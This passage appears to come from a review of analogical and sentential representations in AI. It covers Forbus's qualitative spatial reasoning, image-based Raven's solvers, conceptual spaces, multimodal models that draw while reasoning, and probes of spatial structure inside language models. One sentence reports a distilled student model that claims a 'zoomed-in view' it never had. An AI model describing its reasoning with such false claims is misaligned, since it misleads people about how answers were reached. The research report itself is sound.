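The AI researcher Kenneth Forbus had reached a similar conclusion by trying to do without the detailed layer. In other areas of physics, programs can predict a lot from rough descriptions, such as that one pressure is higher than another. But in *Qualitative spatial reasoning*, Forbus, Nielsen and Faltings (1991) conjectured that no purely qualitative description of space will serve every purpose. They called this the poverty conjecture.

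One of their examples is a wheel with a bump that rolls along a wheel with a notch. If the bump fits the notch exactly and both wheels measure 60 centimetres round the rim, the bump meets the notch on every turn. If the notched wheel measures 70 centimetres instead, the bump fits the first time, but after one turn it lands 10 centimetres away from the notch and the wheels jolt. The description "a wheel with a notch that fits the bump" is true in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict what happens.

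Gears are another example. Reasoning from stored facts such as "gear 1 meshes with gear 2" can lead to wrong conclusions. If each gear in a long row has slightly bigger teeth than the one before, every neighbouring pair can mesh although the first and last gears can't. A robot that stores a house as a list of rooms and the doorways between them has the same problem. Forbus, in *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, points out that the list may be good enough until the robot has to carry a bicycle, which might not fit through every doorway.

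Forbus's solution pairs a metric diagram with a place vocabulary. The metric diagram contains numbers, such as the coordinates of every surface's end points. The place vocabulary, which the program computes from the diagram, is a set of regions within which something important to the task stays the same. His program FROB does this for balls bouncing in a two-dimensional scene, dividing the empty space with vertical and horizontal lines drawn from the corners of the surfaces. If two balls can never be in the same region, the program can conclude without further calculation that they can't collide. If a ball no longer has enough energy to rise above the line across the mouth of a well, it is trapped. To find where a particular ball will land, the program uses the metric diagram to calculate where the ball's path meets a surface.

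In 1988, a later program called CLOCK used the shapes of a mechanical clock's parts to work out how the clock could behave. It computed regions for each pair of parts, then removed tiny regions and merged ones that were very close, which reduced the number of possible states from over 10,000 to 58.

The conjecture is hard to refute, partly because Forbus admits he has no precise definition of "purely qualitative". Forbus and his colleagues base it on examples, on years of failed attempts to do without numbers, and on people's reliance on diagrams or models for all but the simplest spatial problems. It also leaves room for useful qualitative systems, which can infer, for instance, that if region A is inside region B, and B doesn't touch region C, then A doesn't touch C, whatever their shapes.

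The poverty conjecture supports analogical representations less strongly than it first appears to. Forbus allows the metric diagram to consist of decimal numbers, algebra or a fine grid, as long as it has enough detail for calculation. So the conjecture rules out using only words like "small" and "meshes", but not sentences that contain measurements. It does support using two levels of detail.

### Sketches, and a model that keeps everything as images

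Forbus's later system, CogSketch, handles drawings. Its basic unit is a "glyph", which consists of ink and a label for what the ink represents (Forbus, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Hybrid Primal Sketch*). CogSketch computes statements such as "the circle is inside the square" from the ink, and also keeps the coordinates. It then compares two drawings by matching their statements, much as people match the parts of an analogy.

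In one test, CogSketch learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. With fewer than 1,000 examples, an early neural network called LeNet-5 did no better than guessing, while CogSketch did most of its learning from the first 500. With the full collection, LeNet-5 was more accurate than CogSketch. These results make the mixed representation look efficient, but LeNet-5 dates from the 1990s, and recognising digits requires little reasoning.

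Raven's Progressive Matrices are a better test of reasoning. In this intelligence test, people usually see a grid of figures with one missing and choose the figure that completes the pattern. Andrew Lovett and Forbus reported in 2017 that a model built on CogSketch matched adult performance on the standard version, and that problems hard for the model were also hard for people.

Kunda, in *Understanding the Role of Visual Mental Imagery in Intelligence*, describes a system, R2, that does as much as possible with images. It copies parts of the test page into a memory for images, then rotates, overlays or subtracts them. Suppose the top row of a problem shows a square with a dot and then an empty square, and the bottom row shows a circle with a dot and then a gap. R2 subtracts the second picture from the first, which leaves the dot. It then subtracts the dot from the circle and looks for the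 resulting empty circle among the answers, without ever forming the statement "the dot disappears".

If the dot in the circle were slightly out of place, the subtraction would leave part of it behind, whereas the statement would still apply. R2 shows how much a model can do when all the information about the problem stays in images, but its procedures for choosing what to do next are separate from those images, and each test has its own set.

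In a 2013 paper with Keith McGreggor and Ashok Goel, Kunda reported that an earlier version solved up to 38 of the 60 standard problems, about as many as a ten-year-old. Earlier research had suggested that people use images only for the easiest problems, but Kunda's result shows that it's possible to solve some hard ones with images too. This might help to explain why some autistic people show more activity in visual areas of the brain during the test, though it doesn't show that they solve the problems this way. Kunda hopes to combine R2 with systems that use statements.

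### Concepts as places on a map

These models all represent objects in space, but the same division of labour can apply to concepts such as "bird". Some concepts have exact definitions that a program can check by deduction. A triangle, for example, is a polygon with three sides. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that everyday concepts don't work like this. People judge some birds to be more typical than others, as though they compare each one with a prototype, or best example. Other psychologists proposed that people compare a new case with remembered examples, called exemplars.

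Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari (2017), in *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, argue that a model of the mind needs exact definitions, prototypes and exemplars. They say the cognitive architecture Soar favours exact definitions. ACT-R, another widely used architecture, can use prototypes or exemplars, but the modeller has to choose which.

Antonio Lieto's system, DUAL PECCS, stores definitions in an ontology, a set of formal statements about categories, such as "every penguin is a bird". It stores prototypes and exemplars in what the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors calls a conceptual space. Each dimension of the space is a quality that can vary, and each animal is a point. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) explains that a concept is a convex region of the space and its prototype is the region's centre.

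A conceptual space meets Sloman's conditions for an analogical representation, much as Gelernter's coordinates seem to. Points stand for animals, and the distance between two points stands for how much the animals differ. The dimensions don't have to be spatial.

Here is an example with two dimensions, how well an animal flies and how well it swims, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Stored point | Flies | Swims | Distance from a new animal at (1, 8) |
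|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of a bird | 9 | 1 | 10.6 |
| Prototype of a fish | 0 | 10 | 2.2 |
| A remembered penguin | 0 | 8 | 1.0 |

If the program had only the prototypes, it would classify the new animal as a fish. But the remembered penguin is the nearest point, so the program classifies the animal as a penguin, and the ontology adds that it is a bird. According to *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (2019), DUAL PECCS chooses whichever stored representation is closest to the new case and doesn't activate everything stored about the category.

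Conceptual spaces, like many diagrams, need sentences as well because they have trouble representing negation. Each concept is a convex region. If two animals are in the region, so is everything between them, which makes it easy to generalise from a few examples. But the animals that are not birds surround the bird region, so they don't form a convex region, and "not a bird" can't be a concept of this kind, though the ontology can express it easily.

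The evidence from people supports mixed formats less strongly than it may seem to. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) reports that in categorisation experiments, some people seem to use exemplars, a few use prototypes, and others use both. But prototypes and exemplars are both points in the same space, so these experiments support the use of two kinds of information that could share one format. Evidence for two formats would have to show that people also use something like the ontology, and that neither a space nor a set of statements could explain the results alone.

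Lieto, Daniele Radicioni and Valentina Rho tested DUAL PECCS by giving it short everyday descriptions and comparing the concepts it picked with people's answers. Agreement with people supports the system, but researchers would have to remove one of its two formats and repeat the test to find out whether it needs both.

### Do the mixed models fit people better?

None of the tests above shows that a mixed model fits human data better than a single-format rival. Funt, Forbus, and Lathrop and Laird showed that their designs could perform a task, and biSoar reproduced a pattern in human memory, but without any measurements. Only CogSketch, Kunda's model and DUAL PECCS have been compared with people's answers. Lathrop and Laird's scouts found enemy vehicles better than a single-format rival, but that test didn't measure how closely they behaved like human scouts.

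Raven's test comes closest to a fair comparison of formats, because models in different formats have tried it and psychologists know how people perform on it. CogSketch, which uses statements and coordinates, did much better than Kunda's model, which uses images. However, Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell had already written two programs in 1990 that used only symbols. On an advanced version of the test, one performed like an average college student and the other like one of the best. So a model with a single format can also match people's scores on this test, if that format is sentential.

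Those programs did have an advantage, since researchers described the figures for them in symbols, while CogSketch worked out its own descriptions from drawings. The need to produce such descriptions is a good reason for a complete model of the mind to include something picture-like, at least as a stage between the eye and the symbolic description. It doesn't show that people keep using the picture once they have the description.

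A better test would compare the steps that models and people take, as well as their scores. Funt thought it would be "rash" to claim that WHISPER accurately models human problem-solving, but proposed comparing the movements of its retina with people's eye movements as they solve the same problem. WHISPER's retina looked at 33 places, in a definite order, to work out the first stage of the collapse. If people also kept returning to the blocks to check for gaps and contacts, that would be hard to explain with a model that reads the picture once and then reasons only in sentences.

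## Do current AI models reason better when they can use pictures as well as text?

WHISPER and biSoar draw with routines that their programmers wrote by hand. Large AI models learn from data what to write and, in some cases, what to draw. Many of them are multimodal, meaning that they accept images as well as text. Even when a problem includes a picture, though, such a model normally works through it in words. In interleaved reasoning, its intermediate steps include images too. A model can get these extra images in four ways:

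- It can use a tool. The model writes an instruction or a short program, such as "zoom in on this corner" or "draw a line from here to here", and other software returns the altered picture.
- It can generate the image itself. Models that produce both text and images are known as unified multimodal models.
- It can carry hidden visual states, which are strings of numbers that take the place of an image. The model never turns them into a visible picture.
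- It can put all of its reasoning into images, with no separate text.

Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026) report in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* that, in the systems they compared, reasoning with hidden visual states took twice as many computing resources as reasoning in text. Generating images took 30 times as many, and using tools took 45 times as many.

In nearly all the tests below, the model that reasons in text also receives the picture that came with the problem, so these tests measure the benefit of making new pictures while reasoning.

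### Rewarding a model for good pictures

In *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, a unified multimodal model, to draw while solving problems, and called the result BRAID. In the first of two training stages, the model learned to imitate 20,000 worked solutions that mixed text and images. The problems included jigsaws, searches for small objects in photographs, and questions about rooms.

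The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The model tried each problem eight times, drawing up to three images per attempt, and earned a reward for a right answer. The training then scored each attempt relative to the others. If three of the eight are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.48. Each right attempt scores (1 − 0.375)/0.48 ≈ 1.3, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.375)/0.48 ≈ −0.8. The training makes the words in an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if negative.

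Images need a different method because BAGEL makes them by starting with random noise and removing it in 20 steps, rather than by picking from a list of options with known probabilities. BRAID converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the noise removal towards images with high weights and away from images with low ones. A right answer doesn't show which image helped, so GPT-5.2 also graded every image on whether it carried out the intended operation, matched the original picture, helped with the answer, and was unlikely to mislead.

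Hu and colleagues tested the model on seven benchmarks, four of spatial reasoning and three of visual perception.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| BAGEL before training | 59.5 |
| After imitating worked solutions | 62.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning on text only | 62.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning on text and images, without image grades | 62.7 |
| BRAID (text and images, with image grades) | 65.2 |
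| Qwen2.5-VL, same size, reasoning in text | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ten times the size, reasoning in text | 70.5 |

Reinforcement learning on the text alone added almost nothing, so the gain depended on improving the images too. But all the trained versions of BAGEL draw, so the comparison shows only that better pictures help a model that draws. To show that drawing beats writing, Hu and colleagues would have needed a version of BAGEL trained on the same problems to reason only in text.

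Their nearest substitute is Qwen2.5-VL, a different model that doesn't generate images. BRAID beat the version of the same size on six of the seven benchmarks. The exception was V\*Bench, a test of small details in crowded, high-resolution pictures, where BRAID scored 68.4 against 77.0. The much larger version of Qwen2.5-VL beat BRAID on six of the seven.

One of BRAID's solutions shows that a picture and the text around it can be only loosely connected. The question asks for the number plate of a police van. The model correctly drew a red box around the plate but misread it as "OU688EPO". That isn't one of the four options, but the model still chose the right one, OU68 EPD.

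### Reasoning typeset as an image

In *Optical Reasoning*, Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried putting all of a model's reasoning into an image, without training any models. They took existing worked solutions, removed the final answers, and typeset each solution as a compact image. They then gave five models each question with its image, and the models had to answer without any further reasoning.

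The aim was partly to save tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input. Bian and colleagues counted one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 320 by 160 pixels takes up 10 × 5 = 50 tokens. The average solution took 258 tokens as text. The table gives the average percentage of right answers on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and problems with pictures.

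| Model | No solution | Solution as text | As an image, about the same number of tokens | As an image, a fifth of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.4 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 74.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 70.3 |

With equal numbers of tokens, two models scored higher with the image than with the text, by less than a point, and the other three scored 1.6 to 2.7 points lower. With a fifth of the tokens, Gemini's score barely fell, while Claude's fell 15 points. The companies behind GPT, Gemini and Claude don't disclose how their models divide up an image, so the token reductions for those three are estimates.

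These results are more about compression than format, because nothing in the layout of a sentence shown as an image corresponds to the layout of what the sentence describes. The main test also measures how well a model reads someone else's reasoning. In another test, GPT-5.1 wrote its own solutions to graduate-level science questions. It got 68.7% right with those solutions as text and 69.2% with them as images, a difference of one question.

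Another version of the method comes closer to analogical representation, using an image generator, Nano Banana 2, to redraw each solution as a series of panels with diagrams. On a set of algebra word problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 81.5% right with the diagrams, compared with 73.2% with the text and 68.9% with no solution. The gain from diagrams is hard to interpret, because the same model got 79.9% right on the same problems with typeset images so small that they came to about seven tokens. Seven tokens cover roughly 7,400 pixels, and a solution of 95 text tokens has perhaps 400 characters, which leaves fewer than 20 pixels for each character. If nearly illegible text can beat clean text by almost seven points, something other than the format is affecting the scores. The diagrams also contained mistakes, such as a diagonal in the wrong place in a geometry problem.

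### Word problems as positions on a line

A language model can also use a layout without drawing anything. *Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations* (Olivier and Bouraoui, 2025) describes Embodied-LM, a system built around image schemas. According to the theory it draws on, these are simple patterns, such as a path or a container, that people learn from bodily experience and reuse for abstract subjects. For example, people might imagine ages as positions along a path.

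One test problem describes five vehicles at an antique car show. The truck is newer than the limousine, which is newer than the sedan. The motorcycle is older than the sedan, and nothing is older than the station wagon. GPT-4 translates this into a short program in which each vehicle is a point on a line and "older" means "further left". A solver then looks for positions that satisfy all the statements. As with the height list, the program needs no rule for chaining comparisons, because "left of" means only that one coordinate is smaller than another. The only possible order is station wagon, motorcycle, sedan, limousine, truck. GPT-4 also translates the answer options, and the solver accepts an option only if it is true in every arrangement that fits the facts, as "The motorcycle is the second-oldest" is here.

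For a puzzle about who lives in which house, the program represents people, pets and drinks as points inside rectangles. In the one such puzzle that Olivier and Bouraoui tried, two arrangements fit the clues. The Greek resident has the zebra in both, but the dog belongs to the Swiss resident in one and the Cuban resident in the other. The solver can therefore determine who owns the zebra without determining who owns the dog, whereas a single drawing would have had to show an owner for each.

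On a standard set of ordering problems, Embodied-LM got 91% right. GPT-4 got 71% by itself and 75% when it reasoned step by step. Two systems that translate problems into logical formulas got 88% and 89%, and another system, SymbCoT, got 93%. So using a solver for the reasoning helped GPT-4 a great deal, but adding a spatial vocabulary made little further difference. The comparison is rough, because the prompts for Embodied-LM included examples designed for this type of problem.

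Olivier and Bouraoui argue that spatial terms have fixed meanings, so GPT-4 has fewer chances to define them badly. GPT-4 still made translation mistakes. In some problems, it put the newest item at the left end of the line but wrote later statements as if newer items were on the right.

### Giving the model a wrong picture

A model can draw a picture and then ignore it. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, designed a test for this. They collected 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories, and tried to exclude those that didn't require a picture. One model described each picture in detail, and another tried to answer the question five times from the description alone. If it succeeded at least three times, they dropped the problem. Four models then attempted the remaining problems under four conditions:

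- **Text:** the model reasons in words about the original picture.
- **Plan:** the model may also propose changes to the picture, such as circling an object or adding a line, but nobody makes them.
- **Draw:** an image editor makes each change and returns the new picture to the model.
- **Wrong drawing:** the editor secretly alters something that matters to the answer, while keeping the picture natural-looking.

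| Model | Text | Plan | Draw | Wrong drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Only o3 did better with drawings than with text, and only by 0.3 points. Averaging the four models' scores for each kind of problem gives a clearer picture of what happened:

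| Kind of problem | Text | Plan | Draw | Wrong drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and puzzles on a flat page (600) | 47.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| Scenes of three-dimensional objects (200) | 63.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Real-world scenes (400) | 39.1 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.4 |

In the three-dimensional scenes, wrong drawings lowered the models' scores by nearly 14 points, so the models were clearly using the pictures. But correct drawings gave them no real advantage over text.

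Drawing made performance worse on flat diagrams. GPT-5.5 solved 81% of the geometry problems in text, 60% when it only planned drawings, and 46% when the editor made them. More than half of that drop therefore occurred without any drawings being made. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they told the model to produce one step at a time, whereas it wrote a complete solution in the text condition. In the drawing condition, the first step also had to include a change to the picture, whether or not the problem needed one.

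Yan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, grade the most important drawing in each attempt. The requested changes were nearly always relevant, with average grades of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1. The editor carried them out less well, with average grades of 0.59 to 0.63. Two people checked 240 of these assessments and found 93% or more of the judgments at least partly reasonable.

The editor's mistakes may only partly explain why the drawings didn't help. Even when the editor got a drawing completely right, moving from plan to drawing lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on flat diagrams. It raised accuracy by 0.3 points for three-dimensional scenes and 0.9 points for real-world ones, so accurate drawings mostly avoided harm but helped little.

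OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since this test, so the individual scores are dated. A model that draws more accurately might also gain more from drawing.

### Covering up the model's own picture

In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) studied problems that seem to call for a new picture. The model receives two photographs of a room from different positions and must answer a question such as which object is closest to the desk. Neither photograph shows the whole room, so combining them would help. The researchers used 7,921 questions about 1,584 computer-generated rooms to train BAGEL to draw a panorama of the room before answering.

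Their test, called generate-then-blind, lets the model draw its panorama as usual, then prevents it from using the panorama when it answers. The two photographs remain available. If the model relies on the panorama, its accuracy should fall.

After ordinary training, accuracy barely changed. On one benchmark of 1,000 questions, it changed by no more than two points in any of the six groups of questions. The model had learned to draw a panorama and to answer the question, but it based its answers on the photographs rather than the panorama.

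The researchers then changed the training by hiding half of one photograph from the model when it produced its answer. The model could still use both photographs in full to draw the panorama, so the panorama became its only source for the hidden half when answering. They introduced this change, called View Dropout, gradually because the model first needed to learn to draw a useful panorama. Hiding half a photograph from the start left the model 6.3 points worse on new benchmarks.

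On three of the four benchmarks, blinding the model lowered its accuracy more after this training than after ordinary training. In the benchmark that divides its questions into six groups, blinding lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on questions that involve comparing or measuring things, such as which object is wider. It didn't lower accuracy on questions about named rooms or compass directions, which a panorama can't show. Among six groups, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 14% of the time, so this breakdown is only suggestive. The results across benchmarks are better evidence that the model had begun to use its own picture.

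Attention, which measures how heavily a model weights each part of its input, would not have revealed the change. The panorama received 63.6% of the answer's attention to images after ordinary training and only slightly more, 65.2%, after View Dropout. A model can evidently give a picture a lot of weight without depending on it.

View Dropout also improved the answers. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks unlike the training problems.

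| BAGEL's training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3 |
| Answer directly | 35.1 |
| Reason in text, then answer | 32.7 |
| Draw a panorama, then answer | 37.6 |
| Draw a panorama, then answer, with View Dropout | 40.0 |

The advantage of 4.9 points over answering directly is statistically reliable but varies widely between tasks. The model gained 17.3 points on questions about several views of one scene and 10.8 on questions about what someone would see from another position. It lost 7.0 points on MindCube, even though that test requires building up a layout from partial views, which a panorama ought to help with. With a different base model, SenseNova-U1, the advantage was only half a point. The poor score for reasoning in text may also have more to do with the explanations used for training than with text itself. Another AI model wrote them, and the researchers found them inconsistent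 and often imprecise.

Another experiment separated the value of a good picture from the model's ability to draw one. Qwen3-VL-235B correctly answered 56.7% of a set of these questions from the two photographs alone, 67.5% when a correct panorama was added, and 56.7% when the added panorama was drawn by BAGEL. A correct picture is therefore useful, but BAGEL's pictures weren't accurate enough to help. Some of the gain from the correct panorama may come from extra information and not from its format, since a computer rendered it from the complete room, so it may not be what Larkin and Simon call informationally equivalent to the two photographs.

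### Learning from pictures and answering in words

If pictures are useful in training but unreliable when a model draws them itself, a model might do better to learn from them and then reason without them. Yang, Naharas and colleagues took this approach with visual-to-text distillation (V2T). Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher.

Researchers found that images in the middle of a chain of reasoning can disrupt the text that follows. When the reasoning included images, the model became worse at predicting the next words as the reasoning got longer. Adding irrelevant images, such as a plain grey background, made the disruption worse.

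The teacher in V2T learns from worked solutions in which each step may come with a correct picture. The student gets the same text but only the original picture, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Suppose an object is hard to make out, and the teacher, which has a close-up of it, gives the word "bat" a probability of 0.8 and "stick" 0.2, while the student gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The penalty for the mismatch is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33, and training adjusts the student to reduce it. If the close-up corresponds to a region of the original picture, the student also learns to direct its attention to that region.

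On four kinds of problem from the same collection as the training data, V2T got 75.5% right, compared with 61.2% for its teacher and 57.6% for the model that both started from. It did especially well on puzzles like Raven's matrices, where it scored 81.9% and the teacher 65.8%. On a broader set of ten visual tests, the scores were much closer:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model | 57.8 |
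| Trained on the text of the solutions only | 56.2 |
| Trained on text and pictures (the teacher) | 54.9 |
| V2T without the training of attention | 57.1 |
| V2T | 61.8 |
| V2T with reinforcement learning | 63.4 |

The comparison with the teacher is less impressive than it looks, because the teacher was tested without the pictures it had relied on in training. V2T also beat the text-only version, which is a fairer comparison, by 5.6 points. Most of the gain came from training the student's attention. Without that training, V2T scored slightly below the model it started from. So the student seems mainly to have learned where to look in the original picture, which is useful but different from doing in words what a new picture would do.

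The student's text can also be misleading about how it reached an answer. In one example, the student correctly identified a baseball bat that the teacher had mistaken for a walking stick, but it referred to a "zoomed-in view" that it did not have. It had picked up the phrase from the teacher.

### Where each approach wins

The results for the same ten tests include systems that reason with new pictures. Bagel-Zebra generates its own images, and DeepEyes uses tools to inspect parts of the picture. The table shows their scores on seven of the tests.

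| Test | V2T (text) | Bagel-Zebra (generated images) | DeepEyes (tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzles | 66.0 | 74.0 | 57.3 |
| Matching points between two pictures | 66.3 | 70.9 | 39.5 |
| Locating objects | 51.6 | 60.7 | 47.5 |
| Small details in crowded pictures (V\*Bench) | 80.1 | 64.4 | 88.5 |
| Very high-resolution pictures | 64.5 | 51.4 | 69.2 |
| Several views of one scene | 52.6 | 46.6 | 52.6 |
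| Detecting fake pictures | 47.7 | 26.5 | 43.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | 61.8 | 57.8 | 59.1 |

Generated images did best on jigsaws, matching and locating, where it can help to move pieces or mark positions. They did badly on fine detail, probably because a model that redraws a crowded photograph can lose or invent small things. Tools avoid this problem by enlarging the original pixels, which fits DeepEyes's lead on both detail tests. Reinforcement learning raised V2T to 82.2 on V\*Bench, which narrowed the gap, and to 71.3 on the high-resolution test, which put V2T ahead. Text had the best average and the lowest running cost. Together with Yan and colleagues' results on flat diagrams, this suggests that new pictures add little when the original already shows the relevant layout clearly.

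The evidence on whether pictures help is least clear for questions about several views of one scene. In the table, V2T beat the model that generates images by six points. But on questions of this kind from the same benchmark, BAGEL with View Dropout scored 62.4, while V2T scored 52.6, or 55.6 with reinforcement learning. Bagel-Zebra and the View Dropout model both started from BAGEL and both draw, so their training probably explains the difference between them. The 62.4 has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the two research teams scored answers differently. Still, the result fits the generate-then-blind test, in which BAGEL's pictures began to matter only after training that encouraged it to use them.

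## Can one neural network hold both kinds of representation without separate parts?

Vivid and biSoar have two kinds of representation because programmers built both. A neural network trained only on text might develop layouts such as maps and number lines in its internal states, and then nobody would need to build a second component for them. This is a stronger rival to two-component designs than the claim that sentences can do everything, because its supporters can agree that layouts are useful and dispute only that they need a separate component. Sloman said programmers could sometimes build analogical representations out of something else, and on this view training does the same.

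To test the idea, researchers have to examine the numbers inside a network. A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state for that token, which a series of layers then updates. A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in 4,000-dimensional space, so the states for different dates or cities can lie along a line, around a circle or in a pattern like a map.

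Researchers look for such patterns with probes, small programs that learn to predict some fact, such as a city's latitude, from the internal state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but the network may never use it. To find out, researchers change the state and check whether the output changes to match. Even this may not meet Sloman's test, because it can show that the network uses the information without showing that it uses the layout.

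### Maps, dates and a board game

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) describes linear probes trained to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from a Llama-2 model's state at the end of a name. *More than Correlation* (2023) describes similar probes for DeBERTa-v2, which placed major cities in the US, the UK, China and Japan on a world map. If two weighted sums of the state's values give a city's latitude and longitude, plotting them for every city produces a map whose distances represent distances between the cities. This meets the first half of Sloman's definition, but a probe alone can't show that later layers use the map.

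Board games make it easier to test whether a network uses what the probes find. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as D3. The network received neither the rules nor a board. Its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

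Li and colleagues' probes classified each square as empty, black or white with as little as 1.7% error. The researchers then altered the network's internal state until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. The predictions had 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the alteration.

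Those probes were nonlinear, and linear ones had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when they classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") instead of by whether they were black. Adding the "mine" direction to the network's internal state had the same effect as flipping the disc. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support for the hypothesis from seven families of model.

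Sixty-four separate answers to "whose disc is on this square?" could form a table that doesn't record that D3 is next to D4, so these results don't show that the network has anything laid out like a board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for more structure. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each colour, and reads the board from the way the network's state combines them. It was 99% accurate with just over half as many adjustable numbers as the linear probes. When they plotted the square vectors, the rows and columns ran in order along a saddle-shaped surface.

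So the relations between the vectors partly mirror the relations between the squares. Lee and colleagues also changed the colour attached to a square, and the predicted moves changed to match, almost without error. This tests whether the network uses the contents of the board, but not whether it uses the closeness of the vectors for D3 and D4. Paul Smolensky proposed this way of combining vectors in 1990 to show how a network could hold symbolic structure, such as a variable and its value. The same internal state can therefore be read as a board or as a set of statements like "D3 is mine".

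### Adding on a circle

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add numbers below 100. The state for a number has one part that grows steadily with the number and others that go round circles, returning to the start after 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. Together they form a kind of helix. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add two numbers by combining their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. Here is how 27 + 38 would work:

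| Circle | Turn for each unit | 27 | 38 | Combined angle | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 180° | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 steps | 72° | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 steps | 36° | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 steps | 3.6° | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | It is 65 |

The last circle would be enough if the angles were exact. But 64 and 66 are each only 3.6° from 65 on it, so the smaller circles probably help determine the final digit.

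This arrangement fits the definition well, because on each circle a turn by a fixed angle stands for the relation "three more than" between numbers. To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran one of them on the wrong problem, then replaced its state for the first number with the point on their fitted helix for the right number. For addition, this had most of the effect of inserting the model's real state for the right number. For integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving simple equations, the helix worked less well than a cruder summary of the state, so the models' states for numbers probably have other structure too.

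The names of the months also lie on a circle inside language models, with 12 steps. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8, rather than by going halfway round this circle. It gets 14 using circles of 2, 5 and 10 steps, and only later turns 14 into February.

The best evidence comes from moving states between problems. Putting the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Putting the state from a question about the month six months after August into an addition problem tended to make it answer 14, or sometimes 114. For questions the model got wrong, such as the month twenty months after October, the transferred state still gave the correct sum, 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to find the month.

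The calendar circle therefore passes the first half of Sloman's test. It doesn't do the adding, but it does affect the answer later. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the same model's state from one weekday to another, in a layer well after the sum. When they moved it along the curve through the days, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of why the similarity between two states might match their distance along such a curve.

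Tidy circles do not fully explain even the sum. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on month questions without scoring its answers. They rewarded it only for moving its internal states for the starting month and the number to be added closer to perfect circles. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than after ordinary training on the answers. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%, so the improvement must also have depended on something else that changed in training.

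### Where to break a line

The clearest case of a network exploiting a layout comes from a simpler task, predicting line breaks. Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails and computer code, starts a new line before a fixed width. To predict the break, a model needs to know how many characters the line already has, but it receives tokens without their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

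In one of their examples, lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The computation has five steps:

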